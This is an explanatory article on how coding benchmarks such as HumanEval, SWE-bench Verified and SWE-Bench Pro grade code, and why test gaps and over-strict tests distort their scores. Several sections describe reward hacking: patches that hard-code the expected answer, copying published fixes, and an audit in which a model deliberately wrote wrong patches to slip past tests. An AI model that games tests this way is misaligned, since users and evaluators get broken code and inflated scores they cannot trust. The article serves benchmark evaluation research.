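# Why coding benchmarks graded by unit tests or model judges are easy to game, and why their scores are losing trust

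## How coding benchmarks turn a program into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic grader. Researchers use it to compare AI systems that write software. Each system writes code for the tasks, and the grader evaluates that code. The published score is usually the percentage of tasks the system passes. Because the tasks stay the same, developers can compare a new model's score with an older model's.

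Coding benchmarks mostly use two kinds of grader. The older kind is a set of unit tests, small programs that each run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the result. The newer kind is a second language model that reads the code and assesses it. Researchers call this a model judge, a synthetic judge or an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Both are faster and cheaper than having an experienced programmer read the code carefully, but both can grade it incorrectly.

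### Unit tests and pass@k

Researchers once graded generated code mainly by comparing its text with a reference solution, using measures such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts overlapping runs of words. But two programs can do the same job and look nothing alike. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs often got higher BLEU scores than right ones. They proposed running the code against tests instead, since programmers usually accept new code into a project only once it passes tests. They wrote 164 small Python problems by hand, a set they called HumanEval. Each problem gives the model a function's name and arguments and a short description of what the function should do. The model's code is then checked with unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem.

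A language model can give a different answer each time it tries, so one attempt per problem is a noisy measurement. The standard statistic is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, the evaluator draws n samples for a problem (n must be at least k), counts the number c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k samples in which every sample is wrong. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success, and the evaluator averages that over all the problems.

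Suppose a model produces 10 samples and 3 of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five samples from the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. Chen and colleagues showed that the estimate is biased if you instead treat 0.30 as the chance of success on each try and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.832.

The score depends heavily on k, the number of samples allowed per problem. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues introduced in the same paper as HumanEval, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The higher figure is achievable in practice only if someone already has the tests and can use them to pick out a correct sample. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100 samples, but 44.5% when the choice was based on the model's own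 confidence. Pass@1 is therefore the more relevant score for someone who wants one working answer.

### One SWE-bench task from start to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) aimed to be closer to everyday programming than HumanEval's short problems. Its tasks come from real repairs to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. On GitHub, an "issue" is a bug report or a request, and a "pull request" is a proposed change to the code. The team crawled about 93,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. After checking that everything ran, they had 2,294 tasks. In each, the pull request's changes to the tests became hidden tests, which the model never sees. The rest of the pull request became the reference fix, also known as the gold patch.

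OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good one. A user called the function `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and got an error because the function uses a variable before giving it a value. The model receives the text of the user's issue report and the whole SymPy repository at its "base commit", the saved state just before the human fix. It has to find the fault among many files, edit the code and submit a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove.

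The harness is the software that runs the task and collects the result. To grade a model's patch, it resets the repository to the base commit, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the task scores zero. Otherwise a script reads the test log and records which tests passed, counting any test missing from the log as a failure.

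The script checks those results against two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in, so they indicate whether the bug is gone. For the SymPy task, the pull request added a line checking that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests already passed before the fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken something else. Every test on both lists has to pass, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature scores zero.

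The two lists differ greatly in length. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests to check that existing behaviour still works, but only one fail-to-pass test to check that the problem is solved. A programmer wrote that test for one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions. Jimenez and colleagues validated each task by running the tests without the human fix and then with it, and required at least one test to switch from failing to passing. This shows that an empty patch fails and the human patch passes, but not how any other patch would be graded.

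HumanEval appeared in July 2021, SWE-bench in October 2023, SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Pro's successor is SWE-Bench Pro V2. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, that some tests reject correct fixes and that benchmark problems or solutions had got into the models' training data (contamination).

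### When a model does the grading

Tests can grade only code that runs, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that this kind of grading depends heavily on how good the tests are. A unit test also has to call the code by name. If a colleague asks for "Google Books as a fallback source", two good engineers will name their functions differently, and a test written for one version will crash on the other.

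Benchmark designers have dealt with this in opposite ways. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more information: a list of requirements written with reference to the tests and, where necessary, the exact class and function names that the tests expect. The resulting instructions can be long. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows one such instruction, with 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols, as an example of over-specification. *Senior SWE-Bench* instead keeps the request short and uses a "validation agent", itself a language model, to write tests that adapt to each solution.

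Unit tests can't measure some qualities of code. Readable code that follows a project's habits may pass exactly the same tests as tangled code that the next programmer will struggle to work with. People can judge the difference, but having them review thousands of submissions is expensive, so some benchmarks use model judges instead. These judges usually take one of three forms.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same task and picks the better one. A model's score is its share of wins. This ranks models against each other, but the winning program may not work.

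A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), models and people rated short descriptions of code from 1 to 5 for content, conciseness and clarity. Rubrics for whole patches are more elaborate. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds up weighted items but gives zero to any solution that fails a "blocking" criterion. A rubric can also include tests. Most of the criteria in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) are checks that a computer can run.

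In the remaining form, the judge labels the code correct or incorrect. It can be given a reference solution, which makes the job easier, or only the task description and the code. Crupi and colleagues withheld the reference solution in their experiment on Java and Python functions, because someone reviewing new code has no finished answer to compare it with.

Benchmarks increasingly combine tests and judges. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark in which models build 17 web products, and an agent operating a browser works through 544 test plans on them as a user might. A build passes only if it passes every plan run on it. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, yet at most 65% of their builds worked completely. Both figures come from the same software and the same grader, and they differ only because of how the benchmark adds up the results.

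### Wrong verdicts and gamed ones

A grader can mark a wrong solution as correct (a false accept) or a correct solution as wrong (a false reject). False accepts raise the score and false rejects lower it, so a benchmark can have many of both and still have a plausible-looking total.

Both errors can happen without anyone cheating. Before their experiment, Crupi and colleagues checked the CoderEval benchmark by submitting empty functions. These passed on 9 of its 230 Java problems, and functions that only returned a fixed value such as zero passed on another 17.

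Gaming a benchmark means raising its score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. A developer can do this by, for instance, tuning a model to the benchmark's particular tasks. When the model itself scores well under the grader without doing the intended task, this is called reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If passing a test earns the reward and there is an easier way to pass than fixing the bug, training can strengthen the easier way.

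Many false accepts involve no gaming, and gaming does not always produce a false accept, as the SymPy task illustrates. A model might find the faulty variable and repair it in a way that mishandles another input that no test covers. That would be a false accept caused by an ordinary mistake. A patch could instead check whether the input is exactly `(2*x)/(x-1)` and, if so, return the expected expression. It would satisfy the new line in the test and leave the old behaviour unchanged, so it would be a false accept obtained through an exploit. A model might also find SymPy's published fix while the benchmark is running and copy it. The code and the verdict would then be right, but the score would credit the model with debugging that it did not do.

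All of these patches produce the same passing results in the test log. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to look at the patch itself and often at the trajectory, the full record of what the model read, ran and wrote.

NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating on an evaluation when it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. This seems the right standard for judging a score, because a hard-coded answer inflates the result by the same amount whether the model planned it or picked up the habit in training. What the model understood matters more in deciding how far to trust it with real work, a separate question that NIST also considers important.

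An accidental mistake passes only if it happens to affect behavior the tests don't check. Training that rewards passing can teach a model to exploit these gaps, so a gap that hardly mattered for one generation of models may matter a lot for the next.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is best known in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975 in connection with monetary policy, and the popular wording came later. Here, the benchmark measures whether a program passes the tests, but people care about whether it solves the problem.

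Passing the tests has never guaranteed that code is ready to use. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI-written changes that had passed all the human-written tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of work before a project could accept them, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the whole job. METR calls the estimate very rough, and it rests on subjective comparisons with the human version. A benchmark can still rank models correctly despite this gap if every model's patches need about the same amount of extra work.

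Goodhart's law describes what happens when people try to raise a number, and they try hard to raise coding scores. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies use the scores to promote new models and customers use them to choose tools. Deng and colleagues mention that tasks in the SWE-bench style can be used for reinforcement learning as well as evaluation, so that training rewards a model for passing the tests. Some of the resulting improvement will be real skill at repairing software, but some may be skill at passing tests without repairing anything. A model that does the task as intended can then rank below one that does not.

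## Tests that accept wrong code

A function that adds two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A benchmark tests only a few inputs, so anyone who treats passing code as correct is assuming that it also works on the rest.

It is usually reasonable to assume that a program that passes its tests will also work on other inputs, because most programs handle similar inputs in the same way, but this is never certain. A program with hard-coded answers could pass any list of tests and return nonsense for every other input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs, but not that it has none. A benchmark's reliability depends on how many of the wrong programs that models actually write pass its tests.

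### Code that never runs and results that nobody checks

Faulty code can pass because the tests never run the line with the error. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an AI-written patch for SymPy that tries to catch a `SympifyError` without defining that name. Python looks up the name only when an error reaches that line. No test caused one, so the patch passed.

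Coverage tools, which record the lines that run during testing, can find gaps like this automatically. They help less when the tests run the faulty line but don't check for the fault. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The human fix converts the password to text first, but 25 AI-written patches don't. Django's test ran the relevant line with the password "secret", which is already text, so all 25 passed. They break when the password is a number.

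At the extreme, a test can run a function but check nothing that depends on it. Crupi and colleagues, for example, got empty Java functions past CoderEval's tests. They also found a Python problem where returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing", was enough to pass.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a SWE-bench task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Seaborn's `PolyFit` function fits a curve to points with x and y values. The issue asked for the function to handle missing data, which means discarding any point that lacks either value. A patch by an IBM agent instead removed missing values from the x and y lists separately, and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths.

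Suppose there are five points and the third has neither an x nor a y. The patch leaves four values in each list, which still line up, and the curve comes out right. The project's test for this issue covered only data with both values missing, so the patch passed. If the third point lacks only its x, the patch is left with four x values and five y values and stops with an error, although the user had asked for missing data not to cause trouble. The researchers added a test with only x values missing, and the patch failed it.

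Judging from the code, a worse failure is also possible. If one point lacks its x and another lacks its y, both lists have four values and the length check raises no error, but some x values are paired with the wrong y values. The user would get a plausible curve through points that were never in the data.

This patch passed because of both gaps. The test never ran the line that raises the error, and it ran the lines that remove missing values only on data where removing them separately does no harm.

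### What false accepts do to a score

Suppose a share p of a model's solutions is correct. The tests accept all of those, and also a share f of the wrong ones. Then

reported score = p + (1 − p)f

If a model gets 60 of 100 attempts right and the tests accept 20% of the wrong solutions, 8 wrong solutions pass. The reported score is then 68%, which is 8 points too high, and about 12% of the passes are wrong. Studies of false accepts differ in whether they report the 20%, the 8 points or the 12%, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

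False accepts can change a ranking because f depends on the model as well as on the tests: some wrong solutions are much closer to right than others. If f were the same for every model, false accepts would narrow the gaps between scores but keep the models in the same order. A second model with p = 0.40 would score 0.52, so a real gap of 20 points would look like 16.

### An old problem in program repair

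Researchers ran into this problem long before language models wrote patches. Earlier repair tools such as GenProg repeatedly altered a faulty program until it passed every test. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues examined what the patches from GenProg and two similar tools did. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the study, most of the patches that passed amounted to deleting the functionality in question. Deleting a feature can pass a test because it also removes any crash in that feature. Qi's team also built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many passing patches as the more elaborate tools.

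In the same year, Matias Martinez and colleagues manually checked 84 passing patches for Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. They judged 11 correct.

Those tools could run the tests any number of times, so in effect they were searching for gaps in them. Another 2015 study, by Edward Smith and colleagues, found that a second set of tests, hidden from the tool, helped expose bad patches. SWE-bench also hides its tests, so a model can't search against them during the benchmark. But hiding tests does not make them more thorough, and a model can still write wrong code that happens to pass.

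In 2023, EvalPlus extended the study of this problem to code written by language models. Jiawei Liu and colleagues had a language model write extra test inputs for HumanEval, then automatically varied those inputs while keeping their data types. The expanded benchmark had 80 times as many tests and showed that the original ones had accepted wrong code.

Martinez and Franch (2026) studied the SWE-bench leaderboards in *What's in a Benchmark?* and found that submissions from software engineering researchers typically distinguish correct patches from those that merely pass the tests, while papers for an AI audience report only whether patches pass.

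### How many passing patches are wrong

Several groups have run extra tests on patches that had passed SWE-bench. Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept after 93 hired programmers screened the original set. The programmers looked for vague issues and for tests that would reject a valid fix, but did much less to catch tests that are too easy to pass.

For UTBoost, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write new tests for each task, then ran them on the human fix and on AI-written patches. When a patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests were at fault. They found weak tests on 26 of Verified's 500 tasks and on 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original benchmark. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches in Verified (15.7%) and 170 of the 599 in Lite (28.4%) were wrong.

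These figures leave out the hundreds of tasks on which UTBoost found no weakness, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmark. The SWE-ABS team later ran UTBoost's tests on all 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified. The tests rejected 105 of them, or about 1%.

UTBoost also found wrong passes caused by errors in the script that reads SWE-bench's test logs, rather than by insufficient tests. The script mishandled results that ran over two lines, and in one case it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With a corrected script, Yu and colleagues found 79 patches in Verified and 64 in Lite that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing.

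Wang and colleagues studied all 877 passing patches that three agents had produced on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the researchers first ran all of each project's existing tests. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%, and lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

The team then had a language model write tests meant to reveal differences in behavior between each patch and the reference fix. It found differences for 260 patches, or 29.6%. Different behavior isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. Half of the 22 had fixed the reported problem but broken something else.

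They could not tell whether the remaining 51 were correct, because the issues didn't say what should happen. One issue was about a crash when saving a chart from Matplotlib, another Python charting library. The AI's patch and the human fix both stopped the crash. When the saved chart was reloaded, only the human version still gave access to the object that draws the chart, and nobody had specified whether a fix should preserve that access.

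Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong and that scores are about 6 points too high, counting only clear errors. If every uncertain patch were also wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%. Better tests alone cannot narrow that range, because someone must first decide what the code should do.

SWE-ABS strengthened the tests more aggressively, using GPT-5 to write new ones for each task, including some aimed at lines the others missed. GPT-5 then wrote faulty versions of the human fix that still passed, and more tests to catch them. Across all 500 tasks, the top 30 agents had produced 11,041 passing patches. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these, about one in five. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and the leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

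Adding tests for missed lines helped little, raising the number of tasks on which GPT-5's tests caught at least one bad patch from 190 to 198. Adding tests against the faulty versions raised it to 251. The comparison is imperfect because the initial tests may already have reached many of the missed lines, but it suggests that unchecked behaviour is harder to address than missed lines.

Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. They attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Another 7 confused data types, 6 mishandled boundary cases such as empty inputs, 1 had an off-by-one error, and 4 had other faults. In slides for a 2026 conference, Yu and colleagues instead report 46 logic errors and 29 incomplete fixes.

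One of the logic errors involved Django's "Save as new" button, which copies a record. The button should appear for anyone with permission to add records, but the patch showed it only to people who could both add and change them. No existing test covered a user who could add records but not change them.

This study counts a patch as wrong if it fails a test that a language model wrote, but such a test may require a detail of the human fix that nobody requested. The team inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found this fault in 53 and corrected the tests. Even without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the passes.

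Some of the rest is debatable. The issue behind the Django password example, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is only a request to pass the password in a new way, and a maintainer might not think it covered numeric passwords. Given Wang's estimate as well, though, 11% to 20% seems a reasonable range for the share of passing patches on Verified that are wrong.

In the same data, f varies widely between models. The team also tested 29 models that had all used a simple, command-line-only harness. GPT-4o's score fell from 23.2% to 16.8%, so the original tests had accepted about 8% of its wrong solutions. Claude 4.5 Opus's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, so its f was about 39%. A likely explanation is that a strong model's wrong patches are more often near misses, which thin tests are worst at catching.

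Even so, the order of those 29 models barely changed, and none moved more than three places. All of the top 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of each other. The false accepts on Verified therefore seem to matter a lot when comparing entries with similar scores, and much less when telling a strong model from a weak one.

Harder tasks don't come with better tests. The best agent scored only 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, yet the same procedure lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 of the benchmark's tasks.

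### Do models exploit the weak tests?

These counts don't show why a wrong patch passed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 Verified tasks and try to get them past the tests. If one attempt failed, later attempts could use the failure logs. Rajan calls a task "hackable" if at least one wrong patch passed. Of the 49 tasks, 14 (about 29%) were hackable, nine in the first round of attempts and five in later rounds.

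This percentage is the share of tasks, not patches, for which a determined attacker found a gap in the tests. Honest programmers could submit wrong code that passes far less often. The percentage is also a minimum, since a better attacker might have broken more tasks. All 49 came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library astropy, so the figure may not hold for the rest.

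Rajan then compared the pass rates of 134 earlier leaderboard submissions on the 14 hackable tasks with their pass rates on the other 35. Among tasks that human programmers had rated as similarly difficult, the submissions scored 14.14 points higher on the hackable ones, and 123 of the 134 scored higher on those tasks. Rajan takes this as evidence that wrong patches from leading models pass more often on hackable tasks.

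The gap is compatible with that, but also with two mundane explanations. Suppose models solve 60% of the tasks in both groups correctly and the tests for the 35 tasks are perfect. If the tests for the other 14 tasks accept 35% of wrong solutions, the scores will differ by 14 points, even if all those wrong solutions were honest mistakes. Alternatively, suppose the tests in both groups reject every wrong patch, and models solve 74% of the 14 tasks and 60% of the 35. The scores would be the same as in the first case.

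The hackable tasks could well be easier, since a small fix with a simple test may be both easy to get right and easy to fake. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the gap was 25.64 points, so difficulty accounts for a good part of it. The human difficulty ratings are broad bands of working time, and a finer measure might shrink the gap further.

Rajan's 95% confidence interval, from 11.80 to 16.48 points, also treats the 134 submissions as independent evidence, even though they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If a few of the 14 tasks happened to be easy, nearly every submission would show the gap. If pass rates had, say, a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks, the difference between an average over 14 tasks and one over 35 would have a standard error of about 11 points, and a 14-point gap could easily arise by chance.

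The timing also gives little support to the idea that models are exploiting the tests. If training had been teaching models to find weaknesses in tests, the gap would probably grow in newer submissions. Rajan found it in the same direction before 2025, in 2025 and in 2026, with no sign that it depended on which models he included. His comparison uses only records of which submissions passed, not the patches, so it cannot separate exploits from mistakes or from correct fixes.

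### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can also do what the issue asks and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, who decide which pull requests ("PRs") go into its main version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's pass/fail results with maintainers' judgments. For its earlier estimate of how much repair AI-written code needs, METR used its own staff as reviewers.

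Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for Verified tasks. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written the patches. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave a reason.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the most a model could be expected to achieve and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% would count as 50%.

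After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24.2 points below their benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The adjusted gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes when tests graded the code and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The exact figures are uncertain because the tasks in Verified span a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference between the figures reliable.

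Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but also because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The half of passing patches that they found unacceptable were therefore not necessarily all false accepts. The news site The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The mix of reasons differed between models, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores under this standard were still about half of the test-based scores.

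The models were at a disadvantage in the study because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the complaints, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. But METR also helped the models by telling the maintainers not to object to missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files from the patches.

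The setting was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally run. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. METR covered 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would fare.

METR tested whether the gap was growing, which would mean that benchmark scores overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. Scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates. But the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

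## Tests that reject correct code

A programmer who writes tests for a pull request usually already has the fix. The tests need to confirm that the fix works and catch later changes that break it. They can call a function the programmer just invented or check an error message word for word. This causes little trouble inside the project, because a colleague who later renames the function can update the test in the same pull request.

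In a benchmark, the same tests grade solutions by models that have never seen them. If a model gives a function a different name from the one a test calls, it can't read the test to correct the name, and nobody changes the test. The issue report often doesn't specify what the tests require. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests to collaborate, often through long discussions, so the description, the code and the tests don't always match.

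### Two correct fixes that fail

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, optional notes that give a variable's type. For a parameter written `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

In an example from OpenAI's February 2026 article on SWE-bench Verified, the human fix adds a function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import it by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A model could read the type hints correctly and draw the right diagram, but put the new code in a function called `read_type_hint`. As OpenAI shows, Python then stops with an import error while loading the test file, so none of the tests in that file runs and the harness counts them all as failures.

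In another Verified task, sympy-18199, the tests check for work that the description doesn't mention. SymPy's `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 289 (17 × 17), n = 5 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, but the function doesn't return 0.

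The pull request that fixed this bug also closed two other issues with the same function. Its summary mentions support for composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime). The task description contains only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI calls tests like pylint's "narrow", because they accept only one way of doing the requested work, and tests like SymPy's "wide", because they check work that nobody requested.

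Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared all 500 Verified tasks with the original pull requests and discussions. They found 12 tasks like the SymPy one, where the pull request resolved several issues but the description gives only one. In 12 tasks, the person who reported the problem added missing details in a later discussion, which the model doesn't see. They also describe an astropy task where the user wanted an error message saying which columns were missing from a table, but the test accepts only the exact sentence the human programmer wrote.

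Some tests contradict the user's request. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task in which a user asked pylint to stop storing data in a hidden folder in the home directory and to follow a standard that puts it under `~/.local/share`. The human fix used the cache directory instead, and the test requires that location. A patch that follows the user's request therefore fails, and none of the 30 leading submissions to the Verified leaderboard passed.

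### How common such tests are on SWE-bench Verified

These tasks had passed OpenAI's 2024 screening, in which three programmers reviewed each candidate. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

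The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI's percentages work out to 49 tasks with narrow tests, 26 with wide tests and 7 with other problems. OpenAI considers the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the best model or human programmer.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample. Tests that reject correct code make models fail, so they are unusually common among tasks that a model failed. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. Some of the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit could have the same fault, since o3 might have passed them by guessing or remembering the detail that a test required.

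The engineers in the audit found tests that reject correct code. Readers might take the 59.4% to mean that the tests accept wrong code, because OpenAI published it while explaining why it no longer trusted Verified scores. Evidence that Verified's tests accept wrong code comes from other work, such as UTBoost and SWE-ABS. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks, so other researchers can't recalculate scores with those 82 tasks excluded.

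Aggarwal and Hu used two language models instead of engineers to examine all 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, without the reference fix, and assessed whether the tests would accept every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write. Both flagged 117 tasks, or 23%, as having tests that would reject some of these fixes. On tasks whose status was already fairly clear from human reviews and model results, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound tasks. Its accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

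The 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions didn't support. They kept a new version of the tests only if it still failed on the original faulty code and passed with the human fix. They used the new tests to regrade 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

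In one of these tasks, a user wanted Django's login form to state the username box's maximum length again. The original test required the program to store that length as the number 255. When 23 patches were regraded with a looser test, 22 passed, including one that stored the text "255", which produces exactly the same web page as the number.

The 61% is an upper limit on the share of patches that were correct, because looser tests can let wrong code through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Many of these patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. When Claude could choose whether to loosen the unflagged tests, it left them all unchanged, but this is weak confirmation because Claude had helped choose the flagged tasks.

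If all the patches that passed the looser tests were correct, each leading submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. False accepts may partly offset these false rejections in an average score, but the two errors affect different patches, so they don't restore the right ranking. In Aggarwal and Hu's calculation, 28 of the 30 submissions changed rank.

### The same fault in SWE-Bench Pro

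SWE-Bench Pro has more detailed instructions, but its tests still reject some correct code. In July 2026, OpenAI, which had recommended Pro as Verified's replacement, reported an audit of the 731 tasks in Pro's public set.

An automatic filter analysed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran tests and inspected each project's code, partly to see whether a programmer could work out a missing detail from the project's conventions. A researcher made the final judgment and counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five engineers assessed each task, which identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

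It sorted most of the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests require a particular implementation that the instructions don't mention. OpenAI had previously called these narrow tests.
- Underspecified prompts omit something that the tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer. This is OpenAI's new name for the problem of wide tests.
- Low-coverage tests miss part of the requested work, so an incomplete solution can pass.
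- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The 30% estimate covers all broken tasks, not just those that reject correct code. Low-coverage tests cause false accepts, while the other faults mainly cause false rejects. The agent review found that low coverage was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put it at 9.4%. Without those tasks, the agent review's share of broken tasks falls to about 23% and the engineers' to about 25%, so the two reviews disagreed much less about false rejects than about broken tasks in general.

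While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the benchmark, Scale AI and Reflection AI found 141 tasks, about 19% of the original set, whose main fault was a requirement that appeared only in the tests (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). In one task, the instructions said to use the name of an application's folder if no other name was available. Two AI agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample` because the human fix also removed the `.app` ending.

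The tests for a Pro task can reject every solution that follows the instructions, even when the instructions are clear. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task involves an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. The human fix returned false in that case, and the project's test expected false too. Correct code therefore fails when it returns true for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4. The flipt project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had already copied the old test.

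### Which error is more common?

A patch may happen to satisfy an overly strict test, so the number of faulty tasks doesn't show how many verdicts are wrong. Datacurve, the company behind the competing benchmark DeepSWE, tried to measure wrong verdicts directly. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), it took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran 10 model configurations three times, and used a model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. By that measure, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct code 24% of the time and accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time.

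The effect on a score depends on what these are percentages of. Let r be the share of correct solutions that the tests reject. With p and f as before, the share of correct solutions and the share of wrong ones that the tests accept,

reported score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

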